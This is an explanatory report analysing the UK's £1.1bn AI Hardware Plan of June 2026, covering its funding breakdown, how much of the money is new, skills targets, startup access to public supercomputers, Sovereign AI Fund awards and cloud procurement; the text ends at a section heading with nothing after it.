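# The UK's £1.1bn AI Hardware Plan and sovereign compute strategy of June 2026

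## What did the UK announce in June 2026, and why then?

The AI Hardware Plan is a policy paper on how the British government would support companies that design chips and other equipment for artificial intelligence. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 8 June 2026, the opening day of London Tech Week, an industry conference. Earlier that day, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a strategy for "sovereign compute" at the conference. The term means computing power that no other state or foreign company can withdraw from a country, though people disagree about how much control that requires.

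The plan has a headline value of a little over £1.1bn. Sandle, Tabahriti and Young (2026) reported for Reuters, in *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding*, that £750m of this is for a national AI supercomputer due in 2030, and that £400m of that £750m is for new kinds of chip to go into it. Edinburgh is to get a separate £750m supercomputer for scientific modelling and simulation, which is not part of the plan.

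### Compute and AI chips

Compute means the processing power used to build and run AI systems, and the machines that supply it. The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, and running it mostly means multiplying and adding them. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip, or accelerator, does thousands at once. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia.

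These chips do two different jobs, training and inference. Training builds a model by passing huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its numbers until its outputs improve, which can occupy thousands of linked chips for months. Inference runs the finished model each time somebody asks it something. A single request needs little compute, but a popular service gets millions of them and has to answer each one quickly. In language model inference, how fast a chip can fetch the model's numbers from memory often matters more than how fast it multiplies.

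The government is betting that this technical difference gives newcomers an opening. The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) concedes that a small number of large companies dominate the market, but argues that the market is moving from general-purpose GPUs towards chips for particular tasks. The main example is inference, and another is "edge" AI, which runs inside a device such as a car or a camera instead of a data centre. A newcomer with little chance of beating Nvidia across the whole market might still beat it at one of these tasks. The plan also defines AI hardware broadly enough to include firms that make no processors, such as makers of sensors, power electronics and photonic links, which use light to carry data between chips.

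### The machines Britain already has

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a publicly funded group of AI supercomputers for researchers, startups and public bodies. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia "superchips" and is the country's most powerful public computing facility, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. Cambridge also has Zenith, a newer machine that the university designed and runs, which uses technology from the American firms AMD and Dell (AMD, 2026).

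It is unclear whether Dawn is still part of AIRR. Cambridge University Hospitals described Zenith as Dawn's replacement, while the University of Cambridge's *Dawn* page lists both as part of AIRR. The main AI processors in all three machines come from American companies.

Users apply for time in GPU hours, each equal to one chip running for one hour. A small company can get up to 20,000 GPU hours to use within three months, enough to run about nine chips day and night. The whole of Isambard-AI would use that many in under four hours. The allowance is enough to develop and test a product, but far too little to train a model that competes with the largest ones. Longer projects could apply for up to 150,000 hours through a route that closed in January 2026.

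### From the action plan to the hardware plan

The policy goes back to the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, in which the government promised to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. It has committed £1bn to the expansion, according to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026) entry. Ministers have also repeated the plan's slogan ever since, that Britain should be an AI maker, not an AI taker.

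DSIT has been responsible for most of what followed. In the first half of 2026, Liz Kendall led the department as Technology Secretary, and Kanishka Narayan was Minister for AI and Online Safety. Two other public bodies are responsible for parts of the hardware plan. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research, set up the Scaling Inference Lab, where firms test new AI hardware on real workloads. The British Business Bank, the government's development bank, is to invest up to £150m in a new venture fund led by Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investor. The fund was still subject to due diligence and legal negotiations when it was announced, according to *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the government's press release on the plan.

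Hardware was not an obvious priority at the start of the year. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, given at the company's London offices on 28 January, Kendall (2026) said that Britain could win the race to adopt AI but should not try to outrun the United States or China in building data centres. She wanted public money to follow the country's strengths, as lottery funding had followed its best Olympic sports. She listed life sciences, financial services, defence, robotics and clean energy among those strengths, but not chips. She did, however, call AI too important to leave entirely to other countries, and said that semiconductors had "literally become bargaining chips" between nations.

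On 16 April, Kendall launched the Sovereign AI Fund, a £500m government venture fund for British AI companies that the government had previewed in November 2025. Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* reported that the fund typically invests between £1m and £10m. It also offers the companies it backs free time on the national supercomputers and faster visas. In *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, Kendall (2026) stressed that an independent committee would choose the investments. The promise of a hardware plan followed on 28 April.

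### Kendall's argument at RUSI

Kendall made that promise on 28 April in a speech at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. The speech is the fullest statement of why the government wanted a plan. RUSI had advertised it using Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's phrase "rupture in the world order", which refers to powerful states using economic ties to coerce others.

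Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, began with the same argument, that the geopolitical settlement of the past 40 years had broken. Rivalry between states was driving the technology boom, she argued, and technology was feeding political discord. AI mattered most, she said, because economic and military strength now both depended on it. The capabilities of AI models were doubling every four months, down from every eight previously. Control of AI was also becoming more concentrated, with five companies, which she did not name, holding 70% of the world's AI compute, up from around 60% a year earlier.

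She concluded that Britain should keep buying the best foreign technology and welcoming foreign investment, while reducing its dependence in areas of national priority and making itself hard to do without. This is more modest than the word "sovereignty" suggests. Britain would not try to own the whole chain, from energy and chips through data centres to models and applications, as some countries want to. She described the role she wanted for Britain as "a keystone in the global tech architecture", on the view that a country has leverage when others need something it supplies.

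Kendall presented chips as one market where Britain might become such a supplier. She told RUSI that the world chip market was growing by 30% a year and would reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s, so a 5% share would bring the country $50bn in revenue. The 5% share was a hypothetical, and she did not estimate how likely it was.

Kendall had two replies to people who thought Britain had already lost the race to the United States and China. The first was that Britain produced the first programmable computer and the first commercial one, and that the Cambridge company Arm designed the processor architecture found in almost every smartphone. The second was that AI computing is splitting into specialised tasks, each with its own hardware needs, which lets new firms enter the market. The second reply is better. Britain's record of invention shows that it has had good engineers, which few would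 dispute, but that record is equally consistent with Kendall's complaint, in her foreword to the hardware plan, that others too often commercialise British ideas.

The remedy she chose also does not fully match the problem she described, because designing chips is a different business from owning compute. The five companies are presumably the big cloud and AI firms that fill data centres with chips, and a successful British designer would be selling to them. The government hopes for such sales, and one purpose of the plan's Scaling Inference Lab is to show new hardware to hyperscalers (companies that run data centres on the largest scale) and leading AI laboratories. If the plan works, Britain would gain a stake in supplying the 70%, and perhaps some bargaining power with the firms that own it, but it would not own any more of that compute.

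In the rest of the speech, Kendall said she wanted Britain to invest jointly with other "middle powers" and share its work on AI security. Her example was the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It had recently checked the American company Anthropic's claim that its Mythos model could discover unknown software vulnerabilities. Kendall insisted that none of these plans weakened the relationship with the United States. She also rejected calls to pause AI, which she called "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests.

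### The week of the announcement

The government published the plan six weeks after promising it, to meet a deadline of London Tech Week. That is quick for a plan of this size, but several of its parts already existed in some form. For instance, ARIA had put £50m into the testing lab, and the promise to buy inference chips expanded an earlier £100m commitment.

Events in the chip industry had also made the subject more pressing. On 7 June, the day before the conference, the Telegraph reported that ministers would make "strategic purchases" of chips from British firms to keep them in the country. The Next Web's *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* put that report in the context of earlier losses: Arm chose New York for its main stock market listing in 2023, Japan's SoftBank bought the Bristol chip designer Graphcore in 2024, and the American company Qualcomm bought Alphawave for $2.4bn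 in 2025. Meanwhile, private investors were backing new British chip designers, including Fractile and Olix, which had each just raised $220m.

In *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, a long address on 8 June, Starmer (2026) spent a few sentences on hardware. He mentioned the £400m of chip purchases, called them a "generational opportunity" for startups, and promised to turn the government's test facility for AI hardware into a national one. DSIT gave the sums for the supercomputer and the whole plan in documents it published the same day.

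Those documents described British firms as "well placed to compete" for the government's £150m purchase of inference chips, but Reuters reported that the government would buy the chips "from British firms". Raconteur pointed out that DSIT had guaranteed the firms nothing.

Kendall explained the plan from the same stage on 9 June. In *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, she named AI hardware as one of the country's strengths, alongside life sciences and new approaches to AI models. Chips had been added to that list since January. As a precedent, she cited Inmos, a semiconductor startup in which the Callaghan government invested £50m in the 1970s. She said the investment's benefits came largely from the chip industry that grew up around the company in Bristol and south Wales, and from former Inmos engineers who helped to build Arm.

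The hardware plan was one of several announcements that week, and they have different funders. DSIT also held a summit on AI adoption, where it promised more than £200m to help companies use the technology (UK government, *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*). The justice measures are mostly pilots (UK government, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*). The conference programme also included a project on homelessness, but it belongs to a charity (The Royal Foundation, *Homewards announces the launch of the Homelessness Data Lab*, 2026).

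The week's largest pledges came from private companies. AMD and Nebius (2026), an Amsterdam-based cloud computing company, together pledged up to £3.7bn, which is separate from the hardware plan and more than three times its headline value. Nebius will fill its new British sites with Nvidia equipment, and the British projects that AMD described use AMD's own processors, so both investments will bring more American chips into Britain. Ministers welcomed both pledges, which is consistent with what Kendall told RUSI about using the best foreign technology.

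| Announcement | Date (June 2026) | Who is behind it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Hardware Plan | 8 | DSIT | Just over £1.1bn for a supercomputer, chip purchases, research, skills and a venture fund |
| AI adoption package | 8 | DSIT, with companies and trade unions | Over £200m, including £100m for the Bridge AI scheme, which matches British firms with British AI; an AI Economics Institute |
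| Tools for the public | 8 | Starmer | An AI tool for jobseekers; AI tutors for 450,000 children on free school meals |
| Justice measures | 9 | David Lammy, Deputy Prime Minister | AI legal assistants, to be tested before any use in the Crown Court; a tool to help judges schedule cases; automatic transcription for probation officers |
| Homelessness Data Lab | 10 | Homewards, a programme of The Royal Foundation, with LandAid and Salesforce | Projects in six places that use data to spot people at risk of losing their homes |
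| Private pledges | 8 | AMD | Up to £2bn over five years for computing, research and training |
| | 8 | Nebius | About £1.7bn for three sites, with 65 megawatts of capacity across its UK deployments in 2027 |
| | 8 | Reflection AI, an American AI laboratory | Over 1,000 jobs in Britain within three years |

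## What does the £1.1bn pay for, and what is it meant to earn?

The AI Hardware Plan has four pillars: innovation, skills, procurement and investment. DSIT wants them to help a chip company through four stages, which it calls develop, demonstrate, deploy and scale. A startup with a promising design might get a grant to build a prototype, test it at the Scaling Inference Lab, sell its first units to the government for the new supercomputer, and then raise money from a publicly backed fund to expand. The skills pillar supplies engineers for every stage.

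The government wants to cover the whole route because hardware companies often run out of money partway along it. The Council for Science and Technology's *Advice on building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025), a letter from the government's science advisers, estimates that a leading-edge chip costs $50m to $100m to design and about another $100m to manufacture. A chip company has to spend most of this before it has anything to sell, whereas a software company can sell an early version and improve it later. Finding a first buyer is also hard. TechWorks' *Powering Tomorrow* (2026), a study by a British electronics trade body, lists weak demand at home among the industry's main problems, because companies without early customers struggle to prove their products and attract investors.

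### How the total adds up

Five amounts in the plan come to £1,118m, which matches the headline of "over £1.1bn".

| Part of the plan | Amount | What it includes | New in June 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI supercomputer | £750m | £400m for new kinds of chip; £350m for other equipment and the data centre | Probably existing money |
| AI hardware innovation | £120m | Grants and prototyping; at least £20m for the Scaling Inference Lab | Announced as new |
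| Hardware security research | £18m | Work on memory safety and other protections | Announced as new |
| Skills | £80m | £48m for bursaries, schools and teaching; £12m for a doctoral centre; £20m for PhD top-ups | £45m |
| British Business Bank | Up to £150m | A stake in the Playground Global fund | Announced as new |
| **Total** | **£1,118m** | | |

Two-thirds of the total goes on one supercomputer, and a good part of that money will not reach chip startups. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a July notice inviting organisations to host the machine, divides the £750m into £150m for inference chips, £250m for a later round of specialised hardware, and £350m for an established supplier's equipment, the data centre and its infrastructure. Running costs and a possible quantum module may be extra. Raconteur added the £400m for purchases to the £120m for innovation and calculated that £520m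 of the plan would go on buying or developing chips. That figure is slightly too high, because some of the innovation money pays for the test lab.

The £1.1bn total excludes several things that the government describes alongside it. The £500m Sovereign AI Fund appears under the investment pillar, but the five amounts add up to £1.1bn without it. ARIA's original £50m for the lab and the Edinburgh supercomputer are also separate.

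The UK government's plan calls the £1.1bn "public and private investment", while Kendall called it government support. Kendall's description fits better, because all five amounts come from public bodies. Private investors may put money into the Playground Global fund alongside the British Business Bank, but that would be in addition to the £1.1bn. The bank's £150m buys a stake that it hopes to sell at a profit. The remaining £968m is public spending.

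### How much of the money was new

The £750m for the new supercomputer probably comes from money the UK government had already budgeted, although its press release calls the sum "new". The Compute Roadmap of July 2025 included over £1bn for the AIRR expansion. DSIT's notice to potential hosts describes the supercomputer as a way to "continue the AIRR expansion programme", though it does not name the budget.

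The sums are consistent with the £750m being part of the £1bn expansion of AIRR. Ministers had also promised Cambridge £36m from the expansion, according to a February answer by Baroness Lloyd, a government minister, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an online collection of parliamentary answers. Together the two machines would take £786m, which is less than £1bn. In June 2026 the plan still gave the investment in AIRR as "over £1 billion". If ministers had just added £750m, the total would have been closer to £1.8bn, and they would have had good reason to publicise it.

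Smaller parts of the plan also build on earlier promises. The inference chip commitment rose from £100m to £150m, but the extra £50m comes out of the supercomputer budget, so it adds nothing to the total. Of the £80m for skills, £45m was new. The doctoral centre and the PhD top-ups account for £32m of that, which leaves about £13m for the bursary programme and implies that the programme already had about £35m.

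If the supercomputer money comes from the existing AIRR budget, at most £333m of the plan was new in June, and £150m of that is the bank's investment. That leaves at most £183m of new spending on research, security and skills, about a sixth of the £1.1bn.

For a chip designer, though, the change in what the money will buy may matter more than where it came from. DSIT could have spent the whole AIRR budget on established GPUs, as it largely did with the first machines. Instead, it has set aside £400m for hardware that is not yet on the market, a significant increase on previous plans, according to the press release.

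The government has counted its progress just as generously. The Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026), published on 8 December, lists more than £140m of chip contracts, £35m of research funding calls and the £48m skills commitment among its examples of delivery. Contracts and funding calls are real steps, but much of the money for them has yet to be spent, and the bursaries run into the 2027–28 academic year.

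### Research grants, safer chips and a renamed Catapult

DSIT is designing the £120m innovation programme with UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, and the UK Semiconductor Centre, a new body that coordinates the industry. The programme will offer early-stage grants, help with prototypes and money for joint research, and will support companies until they have a prototype that works in tests.

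After the lab's share, about £100m (roughly $136m) remains. By the Council for Science and Technology's cost figures, that would pay for the design of one or two leading-edge chips, but not for their manufacture. Private investors therefore have to cover most of the cost of a finished product, and government purchases give them a reason to invest.

Manufacturing is further out of reach. The Council for Science and Technology put the cost of a leading-edge factory at about $20bn, roughly 13 times the whole plan. It recommended that British companies design chips and have them made abroad, and the government has followed this advice. The government promises that the UK Semiconductor Centre will assemble a "trusted network" of manufacturers, but gives no budget for it.

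The £18m security programme deals with a different weakness. Bugs in programs written in many common languages can let those programs read or overwrite memory they should not touch, and attackers use these bugs to steal data or take over a machine. CHERI, a processor technology developed at the University of Cambridge, attaches limits to each memory address a program uses, specifying which block of memory the program may reach and what it may do there. The processor checks every access and blocks any that break the limits. The faulty program may still crash, but the bug is much less useful to an attacker.

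CHERI has existed for years, and Arm has built a prototype processor with it. But it isn't used in ordinary products, so the programme concentrates on getting security research into commercial chips. Under the programme, the chip design organisation lowRISC will run a Secure Hardware Lab, which the Cabinet Office had announced by December. The £18m covers hardware security in general, and the government has not said how much will go to CHERI.

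The government is also turning the Compound Semiconductor Applications Catapult into the Semiconductor Catapult, which will concentrate on AI hardware and help companies fit their chips into complete systems. The centre is part of a publicly backed network that helps companies turn research into products. Compound semiconductors are chips made from materials such as gallium nitride instead of pure silicon. Britain is good at them, and they are useful for handling electrical power and sending data as light, but silicon still makes up 80% to 90% of the world's chips.

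This partly answers a complaint from the Council for Science and Technology that Catapult services were often expensive and slow for small chip companies. The Council wanted ministers to move money from slower-growing compound materials to AI chips, while keeping optical chips a priority. A new name and focus will not by themselves make the services cheaper, and the plan gives the Catapult no separate budget.

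Companies that sell abroad can seek government support that doesn't count towards the £1.1bn. UK Export Finance, the government's export credit agency, offers guarantees that make banks more willing to lend to exporters, because the government covers part of the loss if a company cannot repay. The agency is also looking at ways to finance overseas data centres that install British AI hardware. Officials will help chip designers with export licences, which matters because governments restrict sales of some advanced chips.

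### Who will design the chips?

Skills get 7% of the plan's money, although design companies cited the availability of talent more often than any other barrier to growth. It appeared in about two-thirds of their responses to a survey that the consultancy Perspective Economics conducted for the UK government's *UK Semiconductor Sectoral Analysis* (2026), which DSIT released with the plan.

The plan's estimate of a 10,400-worker shortfall by 2030 comes from DSIT's *UK Semiconductor workforce study* (2025), which drew on employment data, 82 survey responses, 25 interviews and three workshops. The estimate covers the whole semiconductor workforce, including technicians, and assumes the sector grows by 7% a year. Between 2022/23 and 2024/25, revenue at the same set of companies grew by only 7% in total, or about 3.6% a year, and employment by about 4.4% a year. The shortfall should be smaller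 if growth continues at that pace, but it could be larger if the hardware plan works.

The Council for Science and Technology estimated that chip design alone would need 12,000 new people over five years. The existing industry would need 7,000 of them, and the other 5,000 would meet the council's own goal of 50 new British AI chip products, with 100 designers each. Britain produces about 9,000 electronic engineering graduates a year. If a tenth of them became chip designers, the country would have 4,500 of the 12,000 after five years.

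The government's bursary scheme is small compared with these numbers. It funds 300 undergraduates in 2025–26, 400 in 2026–27 and 500 in 2027–28, in subjects such as electronic engineering and materials science. The Cabinet Office counted 700 recipients by December, which suggests that each year's group is separate and that the scheme would reach 1,200 students in three years. Some would have chosen the subject anyway, and others will take jobs elsewhere. DSIT says one cause of the shortage is the low share of relevant graduates who enter the industry.

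The rest of the training money is for research students and schools. The £20m expansion of TechFirst, a government technology skills scheme, will support 500 more British PhD students, or £40,000 each, and the £12m Centre for Doctoral Training will specialise in chip design. A £3m schools programme, starting in January 2027, aims to reach 30,000 pupils. These are sensible ways to widen the supply of skilled people, but pupils who become interested in chips in 2027 will not be experienced designers by 2030.

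Many companies want experienced designers. Respondents to the sector survey worried about finding senior engineers as well as graduates, and some thought Brexit had made Britain less attractive to foreign specialists. The plan offers exceptional recruits fast-tracked visas and refunds of visa fees. In the short term, that is probably more useful to a chip startup than anything in the £80m.

### The 5% target

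The government justifies the spending by the size of the market. The press release repeats the figure Kendall gave at RUSI, $50bn (about £37bn) from a 5% share. The plan does not quantify its own aims, which include building globally competitive companies and getting more British technology into AI systems.

The government's documents use $1tn for two different markets. The plan gives it as the size of the entire semiconductor industry in 2030, citing a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey, while the press release applies it to AI chips alone. Both could turn out to be right. The Council for Science and Technology expected AI chips to make up over half of a $1tn industry in 2030 and to be growing by 30% a year, and at that rate a $500bn market would double by about 2033. But in 2030, a 5% share of the AI chip market would be worth nearer $25bn than $50bn.

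The forecasts for the whole industry look low. The Council expected sales to grow about 8% a year from $625bn in 2024, but they rose 27% to $796bn in 2025.

A 5% share is much harder to believe. The sector study put British semiconductor revenue at £10.6bn in 2024/25, so £37bn would be three and a half times what the whole industry earns from every kind of chip. That £10.6bn covers the British revenue of 295 companies, including some that make factory equipment or materials, and about half of it belongs to companies with headquarters abroad. Arm alone accounts for almost a quarter. Companies founded in 2024 and 2025 and those in a startup programme called ChipStart together bring in about £23m.

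Britain's chip sector has been losing ground in a booming world market, although the press release describes it as "growing rapidly". World chip sales rose by 39% between 2022 and 2025, while revenue at the British companies that appear in both editions of the UK government's study rose by 7% over roughly the same period. Their value added, which is their contribution to the economy after paying for supplies, fell from £7.4bn to £7.1bn. The study attributes the fall mainly to one large foreign-owned company, but even without it finds growth of only 9%.

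In the press release, DSIT forecasts revenue of about £14bn in 2030 on current trends and about £17bn if growth is high, both far below £37bn. The 2024 edition of the study gave a similar range of £13bn to £17bn, according to the trade association techUK (2024). Perspective Economics based its scenarios on growth of 4%, 6% and 8% a year. The highest rate is the ten-year average for 40 companies. This method would not capture a sudden success in AI chips, but like-for-like growth since the first study has been slightly below even the lowest scenario.

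The whole British industry would have to grow by about 17% a year for eight years to earn £37bn by 2033, and all of its revenue would then have to come from AI chips. In the survey, 47% of respondents predicted growth of more than 20% a year over the next three years, but most of them are small, and 24 large companies earn three-quarters of the sector's revenue. Arm has the best chance of raising the total quickly, because it has begun to sell its own chips as well as licensing designs. But its named role in the plan is to advise on training, and most of the support is meant for companies that have barely begun to sell anything.

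The press release also promises "tens of thousands" of well-paid jobs from a 5% share. That follows from the revenue, because £37bn would mean a workforce of about 57,000 at the sector's present average of about £650,000 per employee. These companies now employ about 16,350 people and already have trouble finding engineers.

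## What is the sovereign compute strategy, and what does it offer British AI startups?

The government does not appear to have published a document called a sovereign compute strategy. When Starmer announced "a new strategy" at London Tech Week, he said it included £400m of chip purchases, a bigger test facility for AI hardware, and support for startups from a "multi-billion pound infrastructure programme". All of these are in the AI Hardware Plan. The infrastructure programme is almost certainly the National Cloud Infrastructure Programme, a scheme for buying cloud computing that is also in the plan.

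Kendall presented the hardware plan the next day without mentioning a separate strategy. Computer Weekly used the phrase "sovereign compute strategy" in a headline, but reported that the £400m belonged to the hardware plan. The closest thing to a published strategy is the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), which came out eleven months before the speech. Starmer's phrase is best understood as a label for the purchasing measures in the hardware plan.

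An AI startup that does not make chips gets little directly from those measures, but it can get time on the public supercomputers through schemes that mostly began before the speech.

### Getting time on a public supercomputer

The right route into AIRR depends mainly on how much computing a project needs. First-time users can try the machines through the Gateway route, described in the UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) notice *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. UKRI also runs the small-business route. In summer 2026, larger projects could apply through the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) or through Sovereign AI, the body that runs the Sovereign AI Fund. The government's *Cloud access call* (2026), a pilot, offered credits with commercial cloud companies instead of time on a supercomputer.

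| Route | Who could apply | What each project could get |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK-based researchers in universities, companies and elsewhere | Up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months |
| Small business | UK-registered small and medium-sized companies | 20,000 GPU hours over three months |
| Open access | UK-based researchers and AI developers in any sector | 50,000 to 1.4m GPU hours over six or 12 months |
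| Sovereign AI | Startups that do substantial AI research in Britain | Up to 1m GPU hours |
| Cloud pilot | UK-registered small and medium-sized companies | Up to £400,000 of cloud credits |

The open access call, the Sovereign AI round and the cloud pilot have all closed. The pilot took applications for only a week in July.

The open access call had a budget of 8m GPU hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. UKRI required applicants to review up to five of each other's proposals and rejected anyone who did not. It arranged the reviews so that nobody could improve their own chances by marking others down. Under the rules, UKRI then sorted proposals into three tiers and could use a partial lottery among the strong ones if there were not enough GPU hours for all of them.

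Users don't pay for machine time, but subsidy rules required companies in the open access call to put their own money into their projects. Compute could make up at most 70% of a small company's project costs for early research, or 45% for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product. A small company using £450,000 worth of compute for experimental development had to cover at least another £550,000 in staff and other costs. Universities did not have to contribute.

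UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which has taken over AIRR from DSIT, also reserve the right to pause anyone's access for high-priority work or urgent national needs. A startup on Isambard-AI could therefore still lose its compute at short notice, though because of the UK government's priorities rather than a foreign state's.

### What Sovereign AI offers

The Sovereign AI route is more generous, offering up to 1m GPU hours. That is 50 times the small-business allowance and equivalent to using all of Isambard-AI for just over a week. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists four tests for applicants: strategic relevance to Britain, technical quality, a plausible path to growth and a real need for compute.

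Companies that receive an equity investment also get visa decisions within one working day and ten free visas for research staff, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Sovereign AI can refund visa costs for some companies that receive only compute.

Sovereign AI has since added a scheme to buy up to £100m of new AI products from startups and other small companies, which keep the intellectual property. The first four challenges cover the NHS, defence, safer AI agents and more efficient computing. The computing challenge is for companies to try out new hardware or software for AIRR, which gives chip designers another possible route to a government contract.

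At London Tech Week, Sovereign AI promised to double the AIRR compute available to the startups it supports, but it didn't say how many GPU hours they had before the increase. In March, Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* valued startup access at around £20m a year, so the new amount may be about £40m a year.

Cosine, one of the first recipients, has a budget of 500,000 GPU hours, which IT Brief UK reported it values at millions of pounds. That implies a price of at least £4 an hour. As a very rough estimate, the doubling would take startups from 5m GPU hours a year to 10m at £4 an hour, or about a fifth of Isambard-AI's capacity. Cosine has some reason to put a high value on its award, and a lower price would mean more hours.

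Even 10m hours would be far less than startups have asked for. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67m GPU hours. Isambard-AI would need almost 17 months to supply that, even with every chip running day and night and no other users. Companies will ask for a lot of something free, so the figure probably overstates what they need. But the gap still means that most applicants will get much less than they asked for, or nothing.

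Some of the extra capacity will come from commercial data centres. Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* (2026) promised £250m of cloud credits from later in the year, and DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* sought a supplier to manage contracts with a range of cloud companies. The July pilot was small, with about 20 projects and at most £8m of credits. Applicants could state a preferred cloud company, but only the winners would get details of which companies were available. If the credits go to Amazon, Microsoft or Google, startups will have more compute, but the extra won't be sovereign in the sense that Starmer's announcement implied.

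### The first six companies

Sovereign AI made its first compute awards on 16 April, to six companies. Prima Mente and Twig Bio apply AI to biology. Cosine builds coding models, and Doubleword tries to make inference cheaper. Cursive is working on AI agents that keep learning as people use them. Odyssey, which also has operations in California, develops "world models" that learn how the world behaves from images, sound and text.

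Underside's *UK Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), a blog summary of the fund's announcement, put the six awards at over 3m GPU hours in total. It wrongly described Callosum as a drug discovery business, so it is not a strong source. But the total is plausible, since it averages about 500,000 hours per company, the same as Cosine's budget.

The fund also agreed a right of first refusal with some of the six, which normally lets the holder take up an investment before the company offers it to anyone else. DSIT said only that the right applied to "a number of the recipients" and did not name them, though The Next Web's report implied that it covered all six. The right gives the public a chance to share in the success of a company it helped for free, but the fund would still have to pay for its stake.

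NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* reported that Doubleword could run inference at 90% to 95% lower cost than other leading providers. Hazell (2026) cited the figure in *UK Sovereign AI* as proof that British public compute was "already delivering real results". NVIDIA made Isambard-AI's chips and Hazell works for the Bristol centre that runs it, so both accounts come from organisations with an interest in the machine's success.

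NVIDIA did not name the other providers or the models it was comparing. It also did not say whether Doubleword's costs included the supercomputer, which Doubleword uses for free. If those costs left it out, the comparison is unfair, because a commercial provider has to recover the price of its chips.

Two of Doubleword's other results are easier to interpret. It loaded models 70 times faster, which saves money mainly for providers that often switch between models. It also compressed a model's working memory of a conversation to a quarter of its size without losing information, so each chip could handle longer conversations or more of them at once. Both are useful, but neither shows on its own that total cost would fall by 90%.

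Prima Mente is using its allocation to develop Pleiades 2, a model that combines five kinds of biological data. The company hopes to use its models to find subtypes of Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and motor neurone disease, and new drug targets. NVIDIA reported that Prima Mente had trained models nearly three times faster on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. Isambard-AI has the older Grace Hopper chips, so the speedup isn't evidence of what the public machine contributed.

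### Has Lumen Sovereign arrived?

Cosine has given the most detail about how it is using its compute. It is building Lumen Sovereign, a large model for banks, defence companies and other organisations that handle sensitive code and data. Customers will be able to run it on their own machines without an internet connection, so no foreign supplier could switch it off.

That risk materialised in the week of the announcement. Hazell recounted that Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from every customer on 12 June, after the US government banned foreign nationals from using them.

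Cosine set itself a budget of 500,000 GPU hours in *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026), published on 8 June. That is far less than the largest models need, and all of Isambard-AI's chips together would use it up in under four days. Cosine is therefore enlarging an existing "mixture of experts" design, which contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. This reduces the computing needed to train and run a very large model. The planned version has 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, but uses only about 49bn at a time.

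Cosine wrote that it would "upcycle" the design and apply "continual pre-training", which both normally mean starting from an already trained model. The company did not name a starting model in its announcement. If it is using a foreign one, some of the training took place abroad, despite Cosine's promise that Lumen Sovereign would be "trained entirely on UK soil". Customers could still run the finished model without anyone's permission, which probably matters most to them.

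Cosine originally aimed to deliver Lumen Sovereign in late 2026. Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* has since scheduled early access for partners in the last quarter of 2026 and the commercial launch for the first quarter of 2027. In November, Cosine's *Sovereign AI you control* still described the model as in training. Lumen Sovereign has therefore missed its target, unless early access for partners counts as delivery.

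The partners include BAE Systems, BT, HSBC and Lloyds. Vodafone Business joined in July, according to Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*. They signed a memorandum of understanding to help define the model's uses and security requirements. This is a good sign that the right customers are interested, but it is not an agreement to buy anything.

### The National Cloud Infrastructure Programme

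The public supercomputers are a small market for British chip companies, and DSIT hopes the government's own cloud computing will be a larger one. The government spends about £1bn a year on computing power and data storage for public services, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt to consolidate GBP 1 bln annual cloud spending*, but departments mostly buy these separately. The National Cloud Infrastructure Programme (NCIP) would pool that buying. The government's hardware plan presents the programme as a chance for British companies to get their hardware into cloud data centres on a large scale and show foreign customers that it works.

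The programme is at an early stage. In July, the UK government's *Introducing the Cloud Challenge Book 2026* (2026) described NCIP as still exploring how to coordinate demand. The UK government's *Cloud Challenge Book 2026* (2026) invited suppliers to respond to five broad challenges, including replacing old IT systems and creating public infrastructure suited to AI. Woollacott (2026), in *Government launches new cloud buying program*, reported the launch on 2 December, but the pooled purchases are still to come.

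Departments are still making large deals of their own. Kelly (2026) reported in November, in *AWS cloud contract could cost Home Office over £1 billion*, that a planned Home Office contract with Amazon's cloud business could be worth more than the whole government spends on cloud services in a year. Long contracts like this could leave NCIP with less to pool.

Public cloud spending is £1bn a year, two and a half times the £400m in the hardware plan for new chips, but very little of it is likely to reach a British chip designer under present arrangements. Much of the money pays for ordinary storage and computing, which need no AI chips. For the rest, the government buys a service and the cloud company decides which chips to run it on. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips, so they have little reason to choose a British startup's.

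Telecompaper listed the programme's aims as better value for taxpayers, more resilient supply chains and more opportunities for British technology businesses. Contracts with British software or hosting companies could meet the aim of more opportunities even if those companies used no British chips. To create a market for British hardware, ministers would probably have to require it in the cloud contracts and accept the cost and risk of relying on newer products.

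## How does the government's promise to buy new chips work?

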